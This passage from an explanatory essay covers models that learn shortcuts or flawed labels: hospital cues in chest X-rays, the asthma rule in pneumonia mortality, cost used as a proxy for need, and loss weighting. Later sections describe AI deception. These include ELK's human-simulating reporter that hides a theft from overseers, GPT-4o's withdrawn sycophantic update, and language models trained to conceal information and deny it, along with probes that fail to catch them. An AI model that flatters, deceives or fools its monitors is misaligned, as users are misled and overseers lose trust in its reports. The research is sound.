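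Poor collection methods created much of this problem. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that image sharpness and contrast helped to predict the label in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three collections may still contain other shortcuts, such as markers. As for harm to patients, DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of the COVID-19 models was probably "rare or nonexistent", since doctors normally relied on laboratory tests.

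### Why the held-out images did not reveal the fault

Both research groups kept all of a patient's images on the same side of the split wherever they could identify the patient. This stops a network from scoring well by recognising individual patients, but not by recognising the hospital. In the first COVID-19 collection, the source matched the label in every held-out image. The collection contained no NIH patients with COVID-19, whose images would have shown whether a network relied on the source.

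The pneumonia data included sick patients at NIH and healthy ones at Mount Sinai, so scoring each hospital separately revealed the inflated AUC that the combined score had hidden. This check requires a record of where each image came from and enough patients of the less common kinds. In the most uneven of the artificial training sets, only 10 of the 10,000 NIH patients had pneumonia, so a random fifth held out for testing would include about two of them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that such shortages make choosing between models unreliable, including models trained specifically to avoid shortcuts.

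Using data from only one hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images.

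### When pooling hospitals helps

Adding a second hospital gives a network more patients and more varied images, but it can also make the hospital a clue to the diagnosis. Compton and colleagues studied the balance between these effects using four public X-ray collections and nine labels. They trained some networks on one collection and others on two, then tested both kinds on the same two collections. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among four groups (patients with and without the disease at each hospital). Adding the second collection lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though the added images came from one of the hospitals in the test.

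If a network uses the hospital as a clue, its accuracy should rise for sick patients at hospitals where the disease is common and for healthy patients at hospitals where it is rare, and fall for everyone else. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 cases. Some of the drop in accuracy may occur even if the network ignores the hospital, because adding a hospital with mostly healthy patients lowers the predicted probability of disease in general, so fewer sick patients reach a fixed cut-off.

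For most diseases, pooling did more harm when the disease was less common at the added hospital than at the original one. Extra data almost always improved the detection of an enlarged heart, but usually made the detection of pneumonia worse. The researchers suggest that pneumonia is harder to see, which would make a network rely more on recognising the hospital, but they did not test this explanation. In Zech and colleagues' unaltered data, the pooled network had the highest score in Indiana, so pooling may help at a new hospital even when it inflates the internal score.

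One remedy is to discard healthy patients from the hospital with the lower prevalence until the two rates match. This improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had done harm, but only 33 of those networks then beat the one trained at a single hospital. It made the result worse in 26 of the 61 other cases, probably because it left less data. This remedy could not be used on the first COVID-19 collection, because neither source had both positive and negative patients. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes another option, training a network to ignore whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, which improved its results at outside hospitals.

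### Cues that carry clinical information

Some cues outside the lungs are medically informative. A portable scan often means that the patient was too ill to leave the ward, and a doctor would reasonably take this into account. Older people were more likely to have COVID-19, so a network that estimates age from an X-ray may predict the disease better. DeGrave said of this example that "the shortcut is not wrong per se", but objected that a doctor would not expect it. A doctor who has already considered the patient's age, and who treats the network's score as independent evidence from the lungs, will count age twice, multiplying the odds of disease by four if age should only double them.

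Whether a cue is acceptable depends on whether it will be present when doctors use the model to make a diagnosis, and whether it will still have the same relationship to the disease. Hospital markings are not acceptable because their relationship to pneumonia changes from one hospital to the next. The link between portable scanners and illness might last for years at one hospital, then weaken if staff began using portable scanners for everyone.

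Chest drains are a harder case because they correlate with a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, almost everywhere. Doctors insert them to treat the condition, so X-rays of treated patients often show one. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network that detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.940 in images with drains and 0.770 in images without them. Patients who arrive at an emergency department with a collapsed lung have no drain yet, and they most need the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues had warned that a model relying on drains could miss them. Testing at another hospital might not reveal the fault if its images also came from patients already being treated.

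### Large pretrained models

Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data for reuse in many tasks. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested two such models for chest X-rays, ElixrB and Ark+. They used software to add a chosen abnormality to real X-rays with no reported abnormality, then checked whether the models' predictions for other conditions changed. ElixrB's predictions rose strongly for every condition tested. Ark+ reacted less, but an added lung mass still raised its predictions for all the other conditions by 20 to 58 percentiles. The models seem to treat one sign of illness as evidence of many other conditions.

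The size of this effect is uncertain because the editing software often added more than the researchers requested. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images meant to show fluid in the lungs and in 35–50% of the images for most other conditions, so a model that reported an enlarged heart in those images would have been right.

Pedersen and colleagues examined MedCLIP, a model pretrained on chest X-rays and medical text. They left its image-processing network unchanged and trained simple classifiers on its internal features. For pneumothorax, the AUC was 0.840 in images with drains and 0.812 in images without them, a much smaller gap than in the earlier network. The classifiers' confidence rose in the later layers, where previous experiments had found that networks pick up localised shortcuts. They interpret this as a sign of shortcut learning, but the drain labels were poor. Three of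 the five "no drain" images they inspected contained a drain. The results show that large-scale pretraining does not guarantee protection from shortcuts, but they don't establish how much MedCLIP relies on drains.

### How common external validation is

External validation means testing a model on data from institutions that did not supply its training data. It is still far from routine in several areas of medical imaging, though reviews published in 2026 report very different rates. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* found it in 2 of 61 studies, *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* in 40 of 213, and *Deep learning and hybrid architectures for atypical and complex bone fracture diagnosis* in 11 of 40, but *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* found it in 69 of 91. These reviews chose their studies differently,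 so their figures can't be combined into a rate for radiology as a whole.

Some of the tests counted as external are also weak. Most of the 40 brain-tumour studies tested their models on a different public benchmark, which could be another edition of the training benchmark, and few tested at independent hospitals. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) searched for studies that reported both internal and external results and found only six that met its criteria. None involved X-rays, and all used existing records instead of following new patients.

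*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2025) cites a review in which most models did worse when tested on outside data, and almost a quarter of the studies reported a drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a good external score can still depend on a shortcut that works at both the training hospital and the outside one. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex about as well in outside images as in familiar ones. If COVID-19 were more common among men at both hospitals, a network could use that difference to score better than chance at the outside hospital without detecting disease in the lungs.

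## Hospital records whose labels measure something else

Testing a model at another hospital can reveal that it has learned to recognise scanners, because the other hospital has different ones. Such a test is much less likely to reveal a fault in the labels if every hospital's records share that fault. Two American medical prediction models had this problem. Hospitals and insurers had recorded the labels correctly, and the models predicted them well for new patients, but the labels did not measure what mattered for the decisions the models were supposed to guide.

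### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project based in Pittsburgh tried to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients they could safely treat at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 hospitals in 23 states in the late 1980s. Each record held 46 findings, such as age, temperature and whether the patient had asthma. The label was whether the patient died in hospital within 60 days, and about 11% did.

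The researchers trained eight models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Each model selected the patients it rated most likely to survive, and its error rate was the share of those patients who had died. When the models selected about 30% of the patients, all eight error rates were below 1.5% and within one percentage point of each other, so by the usual standard all eight had learned the task.

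Neural networks were the project's most accurate models, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up a weighted score for each finding. But the researchers decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients, because a less accurate program that produced readable if-then rules had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

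Doctors consider asthma a serious danger for patients with pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk by Rich Caruana, the project's doctors said the rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death was probably a true pattern in the data. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died.

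Some invented figures show why a true rule of this kind is dangerous. Suppose 25% of the asthmatic patients and 10% of the others would die if they stayed at home. Doctors send the asthmatic patients to intensive care, where 5% die, and the others to an ordinary ward, where 8% die. A model trained on the records correctly predicts 5% and 8%. The hospital then starts sending home everyone whose predicted risk is below 6%. The asthmatic patients lose the treatment that made their risk low, and 25% of them die instead of 5%.

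Cooper and colleagues knew that their records covered only people in hospital, so they explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have tested this assumption, but they considered such a trial unethical because it would have sent some severely ill people home. They planned to study a second set of records that included patients treated at home, and they wanted any finished tool to be tested in a trial before doctors relied on it.

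Newer records of the same kind might not have corrected the model. A patient who was sent home because of the model's prediction and died there would never have entered a database of hospital patients.

The explanation for the asthma pattern is plausible, but it rests on the doctors' judgement. In slides for a later talk, *Transparent ML* (2017), Caruana adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. If seeking care sooner partly explains their low death rate, that part of the advantage might remain when they are treated at home, and the model would be less wrong than my invented figures suggest. We cannot separate the two explanations using the hospital records.

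### How a readable model exposed the rule

Caruana and colleagues infer that the neural networks must have learned the asthma rule because a weaker method had found it in similar data, but nobody saw the rule inside a network. They describe several ways to repair a network, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients or without the asthma column. The project's researchers worried instead that the networks might have learned other patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive unusually aggressive care, and a network could then learn that pregnancy lowers the risk.

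Twenty years later, the researchers returned to the 14,199 patients with a kind of model that people can read. It gives each finding its own curve, which shows how much each value of that finding raises or lowers the risk. To make a prediction, the model adds the numbers from the curves to a baseline and converts the total into a probability. It also includes terms for ten pairs of findings, such as age and cancer, and people can inspect these terms as coloured maps. On this task, the researchers did not have to give up accuracy to get a readable model. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which average many decision trees.

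The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. In this model, a developer can set the term to zero or change it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the rest of the model. The developer can't determine the right size for the new term from the records, so it has to come from medical judgement.

The curves also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the risk, which the earlier project had not noticed. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. But such problems are found only if someone recognises that a curve looks wrong. If treatment had only halved the extra risk from cancer, the model would still have shown cancer raising the risk, and a doctor might well have accepted that.

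As Caruana points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), a model scores better on the held-out test set if it predicts that asthma lowers the risk. The test patients received the same kind of care as the training patients, so correcting the asthma term is likely to make the score slightly worse. He adds that the uncorrected model is a good one for health insurers. The label suits an insurer that wants to forecast deaths under existing care, but not a doctor who is deciding where to treat someone.

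### Health-care costs as a measure of need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used commercial product. By industry estimates, tools of this type cover about 200 million people a year.

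The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year, and its developers treated the predicted cost as a measure of need. This was reasonable in some respects, because sicker people generally cost more, insurers already hold the data, and one aim of the programmes is to save money. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading algorithms, it too judged them by how well they predicted costs.

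The researchers obtained the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood-pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, anaemia, kidney failure and high blood pressure.

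The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so someone who checked it only against its label, cost, would have found almost nothing wrong. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the costs were $35,541 and $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients.

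Every patient in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest discrimination, distrust of doctors, and poverty, which makes it harder to travel to appointments or take time off work. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Patients with a Black doctor accepted noticeably more preventive care. Black patients in the study also had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for dialysis and emergency visits. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* gives the example of emergency visits for complications of diabetes.

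To find out how much the label mattered, the researchers trained new models in the same way on different labels and tested them on patients they had set aside. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model still predicted costs fairly well. The 3% of patients it scored highest accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

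A more famous figure from the paper, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the share of Black patients in the top group, comes from a simulation. The researchers repeatedly replaced healthier white patients in the commercial algorithm's top group with sicker Black patients from below the cut-off, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This used the patients' actual illnesses, which a hospital would not know in advance, so the simulation measures the size of the disparity. Retraining on another label produced the smaller increase, from 14.1% to 26.7%.

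Doctors made the final enrollment decision for many patients, but they corrected only a little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A person who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes, so the new label could keep some of the cost label's error. Both labels also depend on the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from extra help, but some may be too ill for it to help much. NIHCM's *Research Insights* reports that the researchers offered free help to organisations that wanted to remove bias from their health-care algorithms.

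### Why more data reproduces the error

Both cases fit one formula. Let X stand for the patient's recorded details, c(X) for the quantity that people want to know, and Y for the label:

Y = c(X) + b(X) + e

Here e is random error, which averages zero for every kind of patient, and b(X) is a systematic error that depends on the patient's details. For pneumonia, c(X) is the risk of death at home and b(X) is how much hospital care changes that risk. In the invented example, b was −20 percentage points for asthmatic patients and −2 for the others. For the cost algorithm, c(X) could be what a patient's care would cost if there were no barriers to getting it, and b(X) the amount by which actual spending falls short.

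Suppose that training minimises the average squared difference between the prediction f(X) and the label. Because e averages zero for every X, this loss splits into two parts:

E[(f(X) − Y)²] = E[(f(X) − c(X) − b(X))²] + E[e²]

The model cannot change the second part. The first part is zero when f(X) = c(X) + b(X), so the best model reproduces the systematic error in full. Cross-entropy has the same effect for yes-or-no labels, since the prediction that minimizes it is the frequency of the recorded label. With more data, the random errors cancel and the model gets closer to c + b. Held-out labels also contain b, so the test score improves as the model learns b. This is another structural conflict, and it can occur even if the model uses no shortcut. The same formula applies when the labels are the opinions of human judges whose mistakes follow a pattern.

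Four patients are enough to show the effect. Two need $10,000 of care and two need $9,000. One patient in each pair lives far from a clinic and so spends $2,000 less than needed. A simple model uses only illness, and a more detailed model also uses distance.

| Patient | Need | Recorded cost | Simple model | Detailed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, lives near | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Ben, lives far away | 10 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
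| Carla, lives near | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| David, lives far away | 9 | 7 | 8 | 7 |

The detailed model predicts the recorded costs perfectly, while the simple one has an average squared error of 1. Measured against need, the simple model's error is still 1, but the detailed model's is 2. If a programme has two places, the simple model gives them to Anna and Ben, who need the most care. The detailed model gives them to Anna and Carla, even though Carla is less ill than Ben.

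A large dataset makes this outcome more likely. Suppose costs vary randomly between similar patients with a standard deviation of $20,000. With 100 patients in each group, the estimated effect of distance has a standard error of about $2,800, so the $2,000 gap could easily go unnoticed. With 10,000 in each group, the standard error falls to about $280 and the gap is easy to detect. Cooper and colleagues found that their neural network would probably not improve much beyond about 3,000 training cases, and the pneumonia project already had more than that.

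The simple model did better here only because it ignored the one input that the error depended on. A model that ignored illness would have been useless, so this result does not mean that developers should prefer crude models. Deleting an obviously sensitive input is not enough either. The commercial algorithm did not use race, but it did use the previous year's detailed costs, which already reflected unequal access to care.

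### Putting the cost of mistakes into the loss

Even when the labels are right, the usual loss may not reflect what people care about. Failing to treat pneumonia can kill someone, while a false alarm is usually an inconvenience. A natural remedy is to make the worse mistake count for more in training.

Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues had already considered this in their work on the pneumonia project. In *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models* (1995), they observed that the most accurate model may not make the mix of errors that a hospital wants. If a model gives a probability, developers can train it normally and then adjust the probability at which the hospital acts. The project's rule-learning program gave only a yes or a no, so the researchers had to consider how serious each kind of error was when choosing its rules.

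Developers now often put such costs into the loss even for models that do give probabilities. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested whether this helps. If missing pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer can multiply the loss on every pneumonia image by 99. For an image whose true probability of pneumonia is q, the prediction that minimises the weighted loss is

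99q / (99q + 1 − q)

A true probability of 1% becomes 50%, 10% becomes 92%, and 50% becomes 99%. An ordinary cut-off of 50% then makes the right trade-off between the two mistakes. But a developer could also train without weights and apply the same formula to the finished model's predictions. If both models had learned q exactly, the two methods would give identical answers.

The researchers compared the two methods on chest X-rays and on CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs of objects. They used a convolutional network for the X-rays and a transformer, a newer type of network, for the photographs. Each time, they gave one class 99 times the weight of any other, and they trained every version five times. The table gives the average weighted loss (lower is better) and a decision score (higher is better) that gives extra credit for correctly classifying the heavily weighted class.

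| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted in training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Decisions, weighted in training | Decisions, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Lung infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
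| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Training models without weights and adjusting their predictions afterwards gave a lower weighted loss in every comparison than training directly on that loss. The decisions improved less than the loss did, and for two of the lung and heart conditions they did not improve at all. Without the adjustment, the unweighted models did worse than the weighted ones.

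Autor and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing how the loss trains a model to tell images apart from how it trains the model to choose a classification based on what it has learned about an image. Weighting the loss gives the right incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive for learning, because once the model predicts pneumonia for nearly everyone, better information changes its predictions very little.

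Suppose a model can identify a group of patients whose overall risk is 30%, and could learn to divide them into equal halves with risks of 10% and 50%. By the paper's formulas, learning this division would reduce the ordinary loss by about 17%, but the weighted loss by only 11%. Training on the weighted loss would therefore push the model less strongly toward the features that separate the halves.

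This explanation is less certain than the measurements. The researchers note that weights can strengthen the incentive to learn when probabilities are extreme, and only 0.3% of the X-ray training images had a pneumonia label. If a model could divide patients with a 0.3% risk into two equal groups with risks of 0.1% and 0.5%, the ordinary loss would fall by about 4% and the weighted loss by about 8%. The two-class argument alone therefore doesn't explain the pneumonia result. Part of the reason may be that these models had to recognise several diseases, and a heavy weight on one leaves little incentive to learn about the rest. Earlier studies of two-class problems found that it mattered less whether the seriousness of different errors was taken into account during training or afterwards.

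Neither method can fix a label that measures the wrong thing. In the invented pneumonia example, the recorded risk of death is 5% for asthmatic patients and 8% for the others. Weighting deaths 99 times as heavily as survivals would raise the predictions to 84% and 90%, so the asthmatic patients would still rank lowest. A hospital that lowered its cut-off enough to admit them would also have to admit everyone else.

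## Models trained on human judgements of what is true or good

Medical spending was a poor label for need, but researchers could check it against records of how ill each patient was. Labels for whether a statement is true or an answer is helpful are usually somebody's opinion, and there may be no better record to check them against. A model trained on such labels could learn either to identify what is true or to predict what people will call true.

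### The vault and its two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the difference with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. A computer operates the vault's machinery using a predictor, a network that takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted footage and approve the plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. But many plans are too complicated for them to follow, and one of these could let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. To predict that picture, the predictor must have computed that the camera would stop showing the real room, but the predicted footage doesn't reveal this.

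Suppose the developers add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train it on simple break-ins, where people can tell what happened, and hope it will also be right about complicated ones. One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds what the predictor has computed about the diamond and puts it into words. Another, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer. If a thief has taken the diamond but the footage still shows it in place, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

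The two reporters give the same answer on every example that people label correctly, so they have the same loss. Christiano and colleagues do not claim to know which one training would produce. This is underspecification, as with the tanks and the weather, but it is harder to fix. An army can separate tanks from weather by photographing tanks in sunshine, but nobody can correctly label a break-in that fools every labeller. Developers could stage some deceptions and label them correctly, but only the kinds that people can invent.

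Labelling mistakes can break the tie between the translator and the simulator if the simulator can predict them. Suppose the training set has 1,000 questions, and in 20 of them a thief has put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera and the labellers have wrongly answered that the diamond is there. The translator matches 980 labels and the simulator matches all 1,000, so training favours the simulator. Discarding the 20 cases would restore the tie, but training would still not favour the translator. If the 20 wrong labels had instead been random typing slips, neither reporter could have predicted them and both would have matched 980.

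Researchers have proposed adding terms to the loss that favour the translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. The counterexample is a simulator that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible after seeing the footage, so its answers vary but still don't reveal the thief.

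These arguments concern what could happen, not how likely it is. The group wants a training method that works even in the worst case, so any conceivable failure counts against a method. Christiano and colleagues also find it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, because the predictor already has a model of the scene. The simulator, by contrast, needs a model of how people reason, which a network trained only on camera footage might have to build from scratch. A network trained on human writing probably has much of that model already.

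### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Whether training favours a model that predicts human judgements, mistakes included, depends on whether those mistakes are predictable or random. Yudkowsky argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best predictor of their ratings is one that includes the errors. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue, quotes this passage and debates it.

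One participant remembers a visit to a theme park where queues took up about 95% of the time but only about 30% of their memory of it, so a rating of the visit given that evening might be too high. A model trained on many such ratings would learn to give the queues too little weight.

Yudkowsky also claims that a system which perfectly maximised what raters reward would kill them. The regularity of the errors does not establish this, and the other participant in the dialogue asks why a slightly wrong model of human preferences should be catastrophic. The reply is that a slight error everywhere would be harmless, but in many situations people's ratings are very far from what they want. A system that searches for highly rated outcomes would tend to find those situations. The other participant then suggests that a trillion examples of happy people might specify the concept well enough. That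 many examples would eliminate a lot of wrong rules, but not an error that all the ratings share, so somebody would still have to rate the misleading situations correctly.

### Reward models and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

AI companies use ratings of this kind to train chatbots. A reward model is a network that predicts which of several replies a person would prefer. It is an ordinary product of supervised learning, in which the input is a conversation with two possible replies and the label is the one a person chose. In the usual version, the model gives each reply a score r, and the predicted probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is

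1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training adjusts the scores to lower the cross-entropy between these probabilities and people's choices. The company then uses reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to write replies that score highly.

Suppose that two replies are equally accurate and people choose the more flattering one 60% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices has the lowest loss when it scores the flattering reply higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A model whose scores didn't depend on flattery would predict 50% and do worse on held-out comparisons. Because the better predictor gives flattery a higher score, training a chatbot on its scores encourages flattery in every conversation.

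In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

In offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, the update had generally done well, including on behaviour. The small number of users given the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the good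 test results, and it released the update.

The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and it notes that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account describes retraining the model without the new signal, and OpenAI calls the explanation in the longer one an early assessment. It is therefore uncertain how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the flattery.

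The A/B tests also used thumbs ratings, along with users' preferences between pairs of replies and how much they used the model. If people rate flattery too highly, such a test has the same flaw as the training signal, just as the held-out medical costs had the same flaw as the cost label. The expert testers also relied on human judgement, but they compared the model with written principles that discourage sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let qualitative concerns stop a launch even when the A/B results are good.

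### Classifiers that look for truth inside a model

Some researchers examine a language model's internal calculations so that they don't have to rely on what it writes. At each layer, the model represents every word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers run true and false statements through the model, collect the activations at the end of each statement, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether the statement is labelled "true" or "false".

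Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt an earlier probe of this kind for Meta's LLaMA 30b. They trained probes on statements about six of seven topics, such as animals, cities and companies, and tested them on the seventh. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 97% despite this change of topic, so the probes seemed to have found something general.

The researchers then added a negation to some of the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On negated scientific facts, accuracy fell from 81–83% to 37–41%. On negated statements about companies, it fell from 72–77% to 43–56%. About half the statements in each set were true, so guessing would have scored 50%. A probe that ignored the word "not" would be right about a negated fact only when it had been wrong about the original, so it would score about 18%. The probes did better than that, so they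 had not simply ignored negation, but they had not learned truth either. Training new probes on all seven topics and on the negated statements from the other set raised accuracy on negations to only 53–63%.

A developer could keep adding kinds of sentence, but Levinstein and Herrmann see a limit, because people can label only the statements they are sure about. Most of these are also widely believed, easy to check and acceptable to say, so a probe that tracked "true and commonly believed" or "accepted by scientists" would do very well on them. Label errors can even favour such a probe. For example, one of the scientific facts was that humans have five senses, which is a textbook claim but not clearly true. These alternatives resemble the human simulator, and they would mislead people most on unsettled questions, where a truth detector would be most useful.

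Removing the labels did not solve the problem. The researchers also tested a method that trains a probe on pairs, each containing a statement and its negation, without saying which is true. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the two, the loss for one pair is

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part of the loss penalises a probe whose two probabilities do not add up to 1, and the second penalises probabilities near 0.5. A perfect truth detector has a loss of zero, but so does a probe that outputs 1 for every sentence without "not" and 0 for every sentence with it. At the last layer, the trained probes came close to that rule, with average outputs of 0.97 for sentences without "not" and 0.04 for sentences with it, and their accuracy was 55%. The original method adjusts the activations to hide the grammatical form of the sentences, but this did not work here.

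Probes have since improved, partly because researchers now train them on negated statements as well. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes, including several from 2025, on language models playing characters with false beliefs. For example, a model told to be a flat-earther denies that the Earth is a globe, but answers correctly as an ordinary assistant. Most probes separated the two sets of answers well. But each false answer followed a character prompt and each true one followed an ordinary prompt, so a probe could have succeeded by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the character prompt.

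They also built a test in which the true answer disobeys an instruction. The instruction is to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, but the correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones. The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe usually ranks the false answer as more truthful.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | True answer disobeys |
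|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts and their negations, in chat form | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Chatbots usually obey instructions and tell the truth, so obedience and truth go together in ordinary training data. Several probes seem to have learned obedience. The last row shows the researchers' own probe. They added a third topic to the simple facts, along with questions for which the prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer. They labelled each reply by whether it was factually correct, so truth and obedience no longer always went together.

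The perfect score on disobedient answers is unsurprising, since the researchers designed the training data for that case. The 0.976 score with characters is better evidence, because the probe's training data included no characters. Von Klinski and colleagues still expect to find more misleading cues. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for particular cues, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt. Their questions also have undisputed answers, so the tests can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for accepted knowledge.

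Lies that a model has learned in training are harder to detect than lies requested in a prompt. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to conceal information. One of them uses feminine word endings for the user when it translates into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Two kinds of probe and a classifier that uses the model's word probabilities had median accuracies of 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50–0.65 on trained lies (averaging the accuracy on lies and on honest answers). A language model that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected models whose reasoning showed that they were concealing information.

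Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained the language model itself to answer whether it had lied, instead of adding a probe. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training but reached only 0.70–0.75 on other kinds. The detectors may have learned what each kind of lie looks like, such as agreeing with the user or claiming to be unable to do something. The labels were also doubtful, since about a quarter changed when another model reviewed them. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98–0.99 without this training when the researchers asked it about the lies, so the poor results do not show that language models lack the information.

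### When a student does better than its teacher

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) found that a model trained on flawed labels can often become more accurate than the labeller, so such training does not always produce a copy of the labeller. Researchers at OpenAI trained a small language model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels to find out how well it could do.

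They measured the result as the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

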